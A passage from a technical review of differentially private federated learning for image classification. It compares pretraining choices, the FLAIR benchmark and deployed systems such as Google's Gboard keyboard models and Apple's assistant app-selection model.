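- The same X-rays, but with differential privacy (ε = 7.93) during pretraining.

The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model ranks an X-ray with a condition above one without it. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect model scores 100. The table shows scores averaged over the five collections, and the last column is calculated from the unrounded averages.

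| Start | ε ≤ 1 | ε ≤ 3 | ε ≤ 6 | ε ≤ 9 | Without privacy | Points lost at ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.1 | 52.4 | 52.8 | 52.9 | 63.9 | 11.8 |
| ImageNet | 66.8 | 70.1 | 72.0 | 72.6 | 84.6 | 17.8 |
| DINOv3 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 75.1 | 75.4 | 85.7 | 12.5 |
| X-rays | 82.1 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 83.0 | 87.1 | 5.1 |
| X-rays, private pretraining | 77.2 | 77.5 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 84.4 | 7.3 |

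The four pretrained initializations finished within 2.7 points of each other without differential privacy, but were 15.3 points apart at ε ≤ 1. The choice of initialization mattered most on the smallest dataset, which had 12,000 training X-rays. There, the X-ray initialization beat the ImageNet one by 31.1 points at ε ≤ 1 and by 5.8 points without privacy.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues conclude that the kind of image matters more than the pretraining method. At ε ≤ 1, replacing ImageNet pretraining with X-ray pretraining added 15.3 points, while replacing it with DINOv3 added 6.4. The DINOv3 comparison changes the amount of data as well as the method, because DINOv3 used over a thousand times as many images as ImageNet. If anything, this strengthens the conclusion, since about 150,000 X-rays gave a larger gain than 1.7 billion general images.

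The size of the X-ray advantage is less certain. The models pretrained on X-rays kept a last layer already trained on the same five labels, while the ImageNet and DINOv3 models got a new one. The X-ray models could therefore do the task before training on any private data, so some of their lead comes from matching the task rather than the type of image. As Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues point out, they also used half the learning rate of the other models in private training. The randomly initialized model looks undertrained, because it used a learning rate suited to fine-tuning and performed at chance level on the smallest collection even without privacy.

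Training every weight also increases the disadvantage of starting from ImageNet rather than X-rays. On two of the collections, the group tried LoRA, which freezes the network and trains small added matrices. LoRA improved the ImageNet models by 10.0 points on average and the X-ray models by 2.6. The best ImageNet model was still between 1.2 and 14.8 points behind the X-ray model with all weights trained.

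Pretraining on X-rays doesn't always beat pretraining on ImageNet. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also trained on four collections and tested on the fifth. When the fifth came mainly from intensive care, the model pretrained on ImageNet scored 67.4 at ε ≤ 1 and the one pretrained on X-rays scored 66.2. The pretraining X-rays came from emergency patients, and X-rays may differ too much between hospital departments for the pretraining to give an advantage.

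### The objection to public pretraining

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) argue in *Position* that the large gains from public pretraining are misleading because the benchmarks are too easy and the "public" data may itself be private.

They argue that the benchmarks overlap with the public pretraining data. Every class in CIFAR-10 also has a label in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet can already recognise cats and aeroplanes. Private fine-tuning then mostly teaches it to recognise them in small, blurry pictures. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned web images, classifies CIFAR-10 with 96.2 per cent accuracy without any fine-tuning. It uses none of the private data, so its ε is zero. A high private score on such a benchmark may therefore reflect the quality of the public model and provide little evidence about private learning.

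The experiments with JFT and ImageNet are also odd in that they treat ImageNet as the private dataset and JFT as the public one, although anyone can download ImageNet and Google has never released JFT.

Tramèr and colleagues describe two possible worlds. In "Transfermania", public data covers the sensitive tasks that people care about, and a little fine-tuning is enough. In "Privacyland", public data doesn't cover those tasks, and a model pretrained on web data helps little. They argue that researchers can only find out which world they are in by testing on data that resembles sensitive data.

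Differential privacy during fine-tuning also doesn't protect the people in the pretraining data. Tramèr and colleagues describe a man whose phone number appeared online in a report he had sent to the government. The language model GPT-2 memorised the number. A company could fine-tune GPT-2 on its customers' messages at ε = 0.1, call the result private, and still have a product that gives out the man's number. ImageNet has similar problems, since it includes pictures of children and nudity. People who see such leaks from a "private" model may also stop trusting differential privacy where it does protect them, for example in a census.

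Tramèr and colleagues dispute the idea that the harm was done when someone put the information online. They argue that a model can spread the information much further, and that some people never knew it was public.

They also worry about model size. The best private ImageNet models had more than 250 million weights, too many for phones at the time. Users would have to send their data to a server, so better protecting the people in the training data could reduce the privacy of the people who use the model.

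### Replies, and where they fall short

Removing duplicates only partly answers the objection that the pretraining data is too similar to the private data. De and colleagues removed near-copies of ImageNet pictures from JFT. Several results improved when they repeated their experiments with a version that also excluded copies of Places-365 pictures, so duplicates were probably not inflating their scores. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) describes a stricter filter that also removes pictures with very similar content. But with either filter, the two datasets still contain the same kinds of pictures, such as different photos of cats.

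Tests on less familiar images give better evidence. Tramèr and colleagues cite the same 2023 work as evidence for Transfermania, because its models came close to the best non-private results on two chest X-ray collections. They add that it had no baseline trained from scratch, so it does not show how much pretraining contributed. The 2026 X-ray study has such a baseline. Pretraining on ImageNet beat starting from random weights by 14.7 points at ε ≤ 1, but privacy also lowered the ImageNet-pretrained model's score by 17.8 points, a far larger drop than with pretraining on X-rays.

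Tobaben and colleagues' results also weaken one of the objection's examples. Tramèr and colleagues cite a large web-trained model that was only 59.6 per cent accurate on the lymph-node images, barely better than guessing, but that model had not been fine-tuned. When Tobaben and colleagues trained just the last layer of a ResNet-50 on 1,000 of these images, it reached 77.6 per cent at ε = 1 and 81.2 per cent without privacy. On SVHN, however, private training with the same number of images failed badly. A developer therefore needs to know whether private training is likely to work on a particular task. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) mentions a method by Gu and colleagues for predicting how useful a public dataset will be, which could help.

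A more direct way to address the worry about sensitive pretraining data is to pretrain with differential privacy too. In the X-ray study, this lowered the final score by about 5 points compared with ordinary pretraining on the same images, but it still beat ImageNet pretraining in all 20 private comparisons and DINOv3 in 18. The guarantee covered single X-rays, not whole patients, and was fairly loose (ε = 7.93). Tramèr and colleagues also suggest pretraining only on carefully chosen data or on data whose owners have agreed to its use. Mehta and Krichene (2023), in *Leveraging transfer learning for large scale differentially private image classification*, concede that a large, trustworthy public dataset can be hard to find and check.

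### How far the objection applies to FLAIR

The overlap argument applies quite strongly to FLAIR. ImageNet's creators collected its pictures through web image searches, with Flickr among the sources, and FLAIR's photos all come from Flickr. Flickr's exact share of ImageNet is uncertain, but the two collections contain the same kind of picture whichever site hosted them. Their labels also overlap, since ImageNet has hundreds of animal classes and *animal* is one of the FLAIR classes whose accuracy loss from privacy fell most with pretraining.

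Tobaben and colleagues rate FLAIR as low to medium in transfer difficulty because it consists mainly of natural images. Applying their formula to their non-private per-class AP gives 4.0 for ViT-B, 6.8 for ResNet-18 and 16.3 for ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 figure would count as high, so the measure depends heavily on the network. All three are far below SVHN's 52.9.

FLAIR is still a better test than CIFAR-10, because adding privacy removed most of the score on its rarest classes even with ImageNet pretraining. Pretraining alone did not solve the task, so private training could still improve the model a lot.

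FLAIR's "private" photos are ones that people chose to post in public, and Apple removed those with faces. A phone's photo library also holds screenshots, documents and pictures that nobody meant to share. ImageNet pretraining would probably help less with these, so FLAIR's pretrained scores probably overstate the accuracy to expect on tasks that depend on them.

The privacy argument also applies to FLAIR, where ε = 2 covers what the 41,131 training users contributed to federated training, but not ImageNet. If one of those users also has a Flickr photo in ImageNet, the network was pretrained on that photo without any added noise. A search for duplicates between the two collections would show how often this happens. The harm is probably smaller than in the phone-number example, because a classifier outputs label scores and can't reproduce what it has memorised, although membership attacks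 remain possible.

Model size is mainly a problem for reaching the highest scores. ResNet-18 is small enough for a phone, but the best private results on FLAIR came from ViT-B, which is about 340 MB. A phone that trains only the last layer of ViT-B still has to store and run the whole network.

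## How benchmarks compare with deployed systems

Most research on federated learning simulates far fewer users than FLAIR has. Granqvist and colleagues surveyed the 162 papers with simulated results at NeurIPS 2023, ICLR 2024 and ICML 2024. Of these, 142 gave results for 1 to 100 clients, and only six went above 1,000.

A benchmark with 100 clients can be realistic when each client is a hospital or a bank. It is a poor guide to user-level privacy on phones, because a smaller population needs more noise for the same privacy budget. With 100 users, the norm of the noise vector would be about 400 times as large as with the 41,131 users in FLAIR.

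The simulations are small partly because of the computing time they need. On four GPUs, a FLAIR run without privacy took 30.5 hours in Flower, 18 hours in Google's TensorFlow Federated and about two hours in Apple's library. Two groups that used FLAIR with the older code reported cutting back their experiments because of the computing demands. Few researchers can test on real phones. According to *Where is the Testbed for my Federated Learning Research?* (2024), most proposed methods never get beyond a simulation on a single server, so their running time, memory use and energy use on real devices remain unknown.

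### Invented users and real ones

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images aren't divided by user, so researchers assign them to simulated users. The simplest method gives each user the same number of randomly chosen images. A harder version gives each user a different mix of classes, so that one has mostly ships and another mostly frogs. For CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into broader groups, another method gives each user related classes.

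Song and colleagues argue that there is no clear way to measure how realistic such splits are. One obvious problem is that every user has the same number of pictures in the CIFAR splits they examined. In FLAIR, about 1,180 users (2.3 per cent) hold half the photos, averaging 181 each, while the other 50,000 average about four. Of the image benchmarks Song and colleagues compared, only one, made from wildlife photos, was more uneven than FLAIR.

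Uneven photo collections matter under user-level privacy because the clipping norm sets the same limit on each person's update, whether it comes from four photos or 181. In a cohort of 200, about five users would hold half the photos, but each would have the same maximum influence as anyone else.

Granqvist and colleagues gained 3.8 points on FLAIR when they split its photos among users at random, so scores on artificial splits are probably somewhat inflated too.

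### Photos that people chose to publish

Apple collected FLAIR's photos through Flickr's API in late 2017 and early 2018. It took only public photos that were in the public domain or whose owners had chosen a licence that allows reuse. These included works of the US government, so some of the 51,414 users may be government agencies.

The filtering began with a face detector, which removed photos with faces. One human annotator then flagged any remaining photo with identifying details, and another checked the decision. The rules excluded partly visible faces, and even hair or an ear. They also excluded violent, sexual or abusive content, and bodies with tattoos, scars or other identifiable features.

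FLAIR therefore contains mostly things and places, while much of a private camera roll probably shows family and friends. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the filtering may have changed the number of photos per user. Someone who mostly photographs their children could have only a few pictures left. Song and colleagues also state that the dataset does not represent all images, and recommend testing algorithms on several datasets.

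The poorer match with ImageNet probably increases the accuracy lost to privacy, but phones also hold many more photos than most FLAIR users have, which should reduce the loss. Apple's *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* reports hundreds or thousands of photos per device. A device with more photos has more to learn from before it sends its update, and the noise does not increase.

### Where the labels come from

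One annotator labelled the main objects in each FLAIR photo and a second checked the result. To build the list of labels, Apple took keywords attached to at least 1,000 pictures on Shutterstock, a stock-photo site. It removed keywords such as names, places, occupations, body parts and abstract ideas, and grouped the rest using WordNet, a database of word meanings.

Photos in a private camera roll do not come with training labels. The phone's owner could label them, but few people would label many. An existing model could label them, but the new model would then learn the old one's mistakes. User corrections, such as removing a wrong search result, could also provide labels, but they are likely to be rare and to come from a minority of users.

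Scarce labels reduce the number of users who can contribute to training. If one user in 25 supplied a usable label, a service with a million phones would have about 40,000 contributors, roughly as many as FLAIR. The noise would then be at the level of Song and colleagues' experiment, where privacy lowered the per-class AP of an ImageNet-pretrained model by 18 points. The later benchmark almost eliminated the loss from privacy by assuming a million users, but all of them would need to have labelled photos.

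Keyboards avoid this problem because the next word a user types is the correct answer to the prediction, so users label the data just by typing.

### What tuning on the benchmark hides

For FLAIR, Song and colleagues searched over 160 combinations of settings: four server learning rates, two numbers of rounds, two device learning rates, five numbers of passes over each user's photos and two clipping quantiles. The stated ε = 2 covers a single training run.

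The search harmed nobody, because the photos were already public. If a company ran the same search on private photos, its total ε would be much higher than 2. Suppose it ran all 160 combinations on the same 41,131 people, each at ε = 2, and an outsider could see every resulting model. Under the central-limit approximation, μ grows with the square root of the number of runs, from 0.497 to about 6.3, which gives a total ε of about 46. If the company released only the best model, chosen with the private selection method that triples ε, the total would be about 6.

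A company could instead keep the total at ε = 2 by adding more noise to every run, or it could try fewer settings. Either choice would lower the private model's accuracy. The benchmark therefore understates the accuracy lost to privacy when a developer has to tune on users' data, although tuning on public or simulated data can avoid part of the problem.

Poorly chosen settings can also make private training diverge. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations for a model in Apple's virtual assistant. Training often diverged at server learning rates between 0.1 and 0.9, while 0.0005 gave consistently good results. It also diverged when devices made more than three passes over their data.

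### Google's keyboard models

The deployments with the fullest public record are the language models in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which suggest the next word and help rank possible corrections. Google Research's *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* announced the first, a model for people typing in Spanish, in 2022. By early 2024, Google had launched more than thirty such models in at least 15 countries, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024). Their ε ranged from 0.994 to 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

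Xu and colleagues give details for about twenty of them. The models are small recurrent networks with 2.4 to 6.4 million weights. Google estimated populations of 0.8 to 16.6 million devices, depending on the language and country. Each round used at least 6,500 devices, and training took between 430 and 3,600 rounds.

Google can't draw the random, secret cohort that FLAIR's privacy accounting assumes, because it has little control over which phones are available. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) describes the alternative, a timer on each phone that makes it wait, usually for two to six days, before it can take part again. The timer limits how many times each phone can take part and spaces those times out.

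Keeping the cohort secret greatly reduces the noise needed for a given ε. In the FLAIR example, if users took turns in a fixed, publicly known order, each would take part in 608 of the 5,000 rounds. Then μ would be √608/z, and ε = 2 would require a noise multiplier z of about 50 instead of 17. With a million users, z would rise from about 1.1 to 12. These figures assume independent noise in each round. Google uses correlated noise, which offsets much of this increase.

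The table shows five of the next-word models. Google measured the change in accuracy in live tests against the model that each one replaced.

| Model | Estimated devices | Rounds | Wait between turns | Most turns per phone | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Change in accuracy | Model replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 530 | 2 days | 8 | 13.7 | +7.8% | Word-count model |
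| German, Germany | 3.2 million | 930 | 2 days | 4 | 6.4 | +12.5% | Word-count model |
| English, India | 7.7 million | 1,290 | 4 days | 6 | 10.4 | +0.4% | Network without privacy |
| English, US | 13 million | 2,800 | 2 days | 7 | 11.2 | +0.1% | Network without privacy |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 6 days | 3 | 6.2 | +0.3% | Network without privacy |

(Xu and colleagues report the guarantees for these models as zCDP, a related measure written ρ, and the ε values here are conversions.)

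A large population alone does not give a strong privacy guarantee. The US model had about 16 times as many devices as the Portuguese one, but its ε was still 11.2, because phones could rejoin training after two days and training ran for many rounds. Google trained another US model with a six-day wait and half as many rounds. Its ε was 4.49, and its accuracy was about the same.

The last three rows are the closest to a live measurement of the performance lost to privacy, and they suggest that the loss was close to zero. But each test compared two complete training recipes that differed in more than the noise. The private models started from weights pretrained on public web text, which saved about 1,000 rounds in one test. Xu and colleagues do not report that the older networks were pretrained in the same way, so better pretraining may have hidden a real loss from the noise.

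Average accuracy in live use can also obscure losses on rare cases. Next-word accuracy depends mostly on common words, as overall AP depends mostly on common classes, so a keyboard model could stop predicting many rare words correctly with little change in its score. There was little sign of this at moderate noise in the earlier Reddit experiments, but the published keyboard results don't include accuracy by word frequency.

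These values can't be compared directly with FLAIR's ε = 2, because Google uses a much smaller δ. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the FLAIR run would have an ε of about 3.1 by the central-limit estimate, making it more private than any model in the table but less private than Google's most private model.

Google's guarantee also covers a device, which is the same as covering a person only if each person uses one device. If someone's phone and tablet both helped train the model with ε = 4.49, the guarantee for that person would weaken to about ε = 9.6. Song and colleagues instead protect everything under one Flickr account.

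### Apple's app-selection model

Ji and colleagues describe a model that chooses which app should answer a request to Apple's virtual assistant. If someone asks for music without naming an app, the model picks one based on their habits. The label comes from what the user does next, so, as with the keyboard, no one has to label the data by hand.

The first simulation used 788,000 data points and treated each as a separate user. Without federated learning or privacy, the model was 85.6 per cent accurate. Private federated training from random weights, at ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶, reached 85.2 per cent with 10,000 devices per round and 83.0 per cent with 1,000, both after 500 rounds. The drops of 0.4 and 2.6 points include any loss from federated training itself. Training with 10,000 devices per round also made ten times as many passes over the data, so noise alone does not explain the difference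 between the two results.

In a further simulation, Apple started from a model it had already trained on other data of its own. Training only the top layer gave better results than training all the layers, and both beat training from scratch. Tobaben and colleagues found the same order for a pretrained ResNet-18 on FLAIR. The privacy guarantee in Apple's simulation did not cover the people whose data was used for pretraining.

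On real devices, the privately trained model opened the right app without asking in 89.86 per cent of interactions, compared with 89.18 per cent for the existing model. Apple then ran a two-week live test on about 15 million devices. The task completion rate rose by 0.07 per cent, and the assistant asked users to choose between apps 15.6 per cent less often.

These results do not isolate the accuracy lost to privacy, because the existing model was trained on older data on Apple's servers. Ji and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to changes in users' behaviour since that data was collected. Benchmarks compare private and non-private training on the same data, but a company may have to choose between private training on new data and non-private training on old data. In that case, the private model can be more accurate.

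Ji and colleagues omit much of the information needed for a comparison with FLAIR, including the model's size and the ε of the live training. The published text has the words "ABSOLUTE NUMBER" where the number of eligible devices should appear. The server can restrict training to devices with certain software versions or kinds of data, but the paper does not explain how the server chooses a cohort from those devices.

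### Training on secure servers

Google has since moved some keyboard training off the phone. This training runs in trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a server's processor that hide data even from the server's operator and can prove which program they are running. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes an earlier use of these environments in Gboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to training models.

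Each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once, together with a policy that lists the only programs allowed to process it. A key service, itself in secure hardware, releases the decryption key only to those programs. Google publishes the programs in a public log, so outsiders can check that they add the promised noise. The training then runs entirely on the servers, and Google's engineers see only the noised models. The keys expire after a set period, such as 30 days.

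By the older definition, this is no longer federated learning, because the data leave the phone. *Federated Learning in Practice*, by Daly, Eichner and colleagues at Google (2024), had already proposed a definition based on users' control over their data.

The new system reduces the noise mainly by improving the schedule. In the old system, training a Japanese model for 3,000 rounds took 38 days and used 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

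Because the server holds the uploads before training begins, it can space out each phone's turns as evenly as possible. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, this reduced the maximum number of turns per phone from eight to three and raised the minimum gap between turns from 561 rounds to 1,822. The noise multiplier needed for the same level of privacy fell from 9.54 to 5.16.

Google tested an English model trained this way against the existing model, with 3.5 million devices in each group. Typing speed and the share of words people corrected were about the same, while ρ fell from 0.641 to 0.215, which lowers ε from about 7.5 to 4.1 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The existing model was also private, so the test measured the new system's improvement over it, not how much privacy reduces quality. Google tried only one configuration per model, so tuning might improve the result.

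Secure servers could also make FLAIR's assumption of a secret cohort realistic. Google's operators can currently see which uploads each round uses, though not what they contain. Daly, Xiao and colleagues suggest hiding the selection by shuffling the uploads or by loading more than each round needs. They acknowledge that current processors, on whose security the whole arrangement depends, have known weaknesses.

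For image models, the more important change may be that phones no longer have to do the training. In a 2024 Google review, Daly, Eichner and colleagues report that production systems could reliably train only models with millions of weights, and that phones' memory and computing power had become the main obstacle. ResNet-18 is close to that limit, and ViT-B is far beyond it. The new system has so far trained models of up to 10 million weights, and larger ones may need GPUs inside the secure hardware. Photos are also much larger than typed sentences, so the uploads would be larger.

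### No published image classifier

No company appears to have publicly described a deployed image classifier trained across people's own devices with user-level differential privacy. Google's 2024 review lists keyboard features, spoken-keyword detection, text selection and suggested replies, but no image classifier. According to the review, Google added too little noise when training its text-selection model to give a meaningful formal guarantee, and relied on tests for memorised data instead. Meta (2022) described federated learning with differential privacy as a technology it was still evaluating.

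The abstract of Xu and colleagues' face-recognition paper mentions earlier small on-device image classifiers trained with user-level privacy, but doesn't name a product.

Apple's work on "iconic scenes" comes closest to private learning from people's photo libraries. It helps the Photos app choose cover pictures by learning what people photograph at popular places. A model already on the phone labels each photo with categories such as *person* or *sky*. If the owner has opted in, the phone picks one random pair of a place and a category, for example Central Park and *person*. It encodes the pair as a long list of zeros with a single 1, and randomly flips some entries. It then splits the noisy list into two encrypted shares, each meaningless alone, and sends one to each of two separate servers. Only the combined totals from 150,000 phones can be read.

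Apple learned the frequencies of 4.5 million place-category pairs, covering 1.5 million places and 100 categories. *Unified Locational Differential Privacy Framework* (Priyanshu, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) gives the guarantee as ε = 1 and δ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Apple produced a table of counts and did not train a classifier on the photos. Counting is also much easier than training, because each phone reports one fact once, whereas a FLAIR user sends millions of numbers in each of about 600 rounds, assuming a cohort of 5,000.

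Even so, Apple had trouble learning rare patterns, as models do with FLAIR's rare classes. Its first version, which used only local noise, could find only the most prominent patterns. Useful counts are still harder to learn in places with few visitors, where each person's data is hidden among fewer others'. Apple mentions training by gradient descent as a possible next step for tasks with reliable labels.

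The closest deployed image model is a federated model that outlines plants in photographs from three research farms in New York, as part of a system that monitors soil nitrogen (Lei, Abid and colleagues, 2026, *Private Computation Space*). Differential privacy at ε = 10 lowered its Dice score, which measures how well the predicted outline overlaps the true one, from 0.85 to 0.71. This is a 16 per cent loss under a much looser privacy budget than FLAIR's. But the guarantee covers single images, there are only a few sites, and outlining plants is a different task, so the result is weak evidence about accuracy on phones.

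### Differences that raise or lower the cost

The table compares Song and colleagues' FLAIR experiment with deployed systems. The last column shows how the accuracy lost to differential privacy would likely change if a developer moved from the benchmark to a deployment with photos.

| | FLAIR benchmark | Deployed systems | Likely change in privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 41,131 users | 0.8 to 16.6 million devices per Gboard model in 2023 | Much lower, if enough users have labelled photos |
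| Choice of users | Random and secret | Phones that are available, with a timer | Higher, though correlated noise recovers much of the loss |
| Rounds | 5,000 | 430 to 3,600 for Gboard in 2023 | Lower with fewer rounds |
| Weights trained | 11.2 million | Up to 10 million | Slightly lower |
| Privacy budget | ε = 2, or about 3.1 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | ε from 0.994 to 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for Gboard | Lower under the looser budgets, with weaker protection |
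| Unit protected | One Flickr account | One device | Lower for people with several devices, with weaker protection |
| Labels | Two annotators per photo | Typed words and app choices; no ready source for photos | Higher |
| Photos per user | Mostly 1 to 10 | Hundreds or thousands | Probably lower |
| Content | Public photos without faces | Everything in the camera roll | Probably higher from an ImageNet start |
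| Tuning | Up to 160 combinations, not counted in ε | Fewer trials on real devices, usually not counted | Higher |
| Comparison model | Same data, no noise | Often an older model | Looks lower, because fresher data or pretraining can hide the loss |
| Score | Per-class and overall AP | Averages over live use | Looks lower, because rare cases count for little |

The number of users has by far the largest effect of the differences that can be estimated. Granqvist and colleagues' million-user scores already include the benefit of a large population, and most of the remaining differences that affect photos would increase the accuracy loss relative to those scores.
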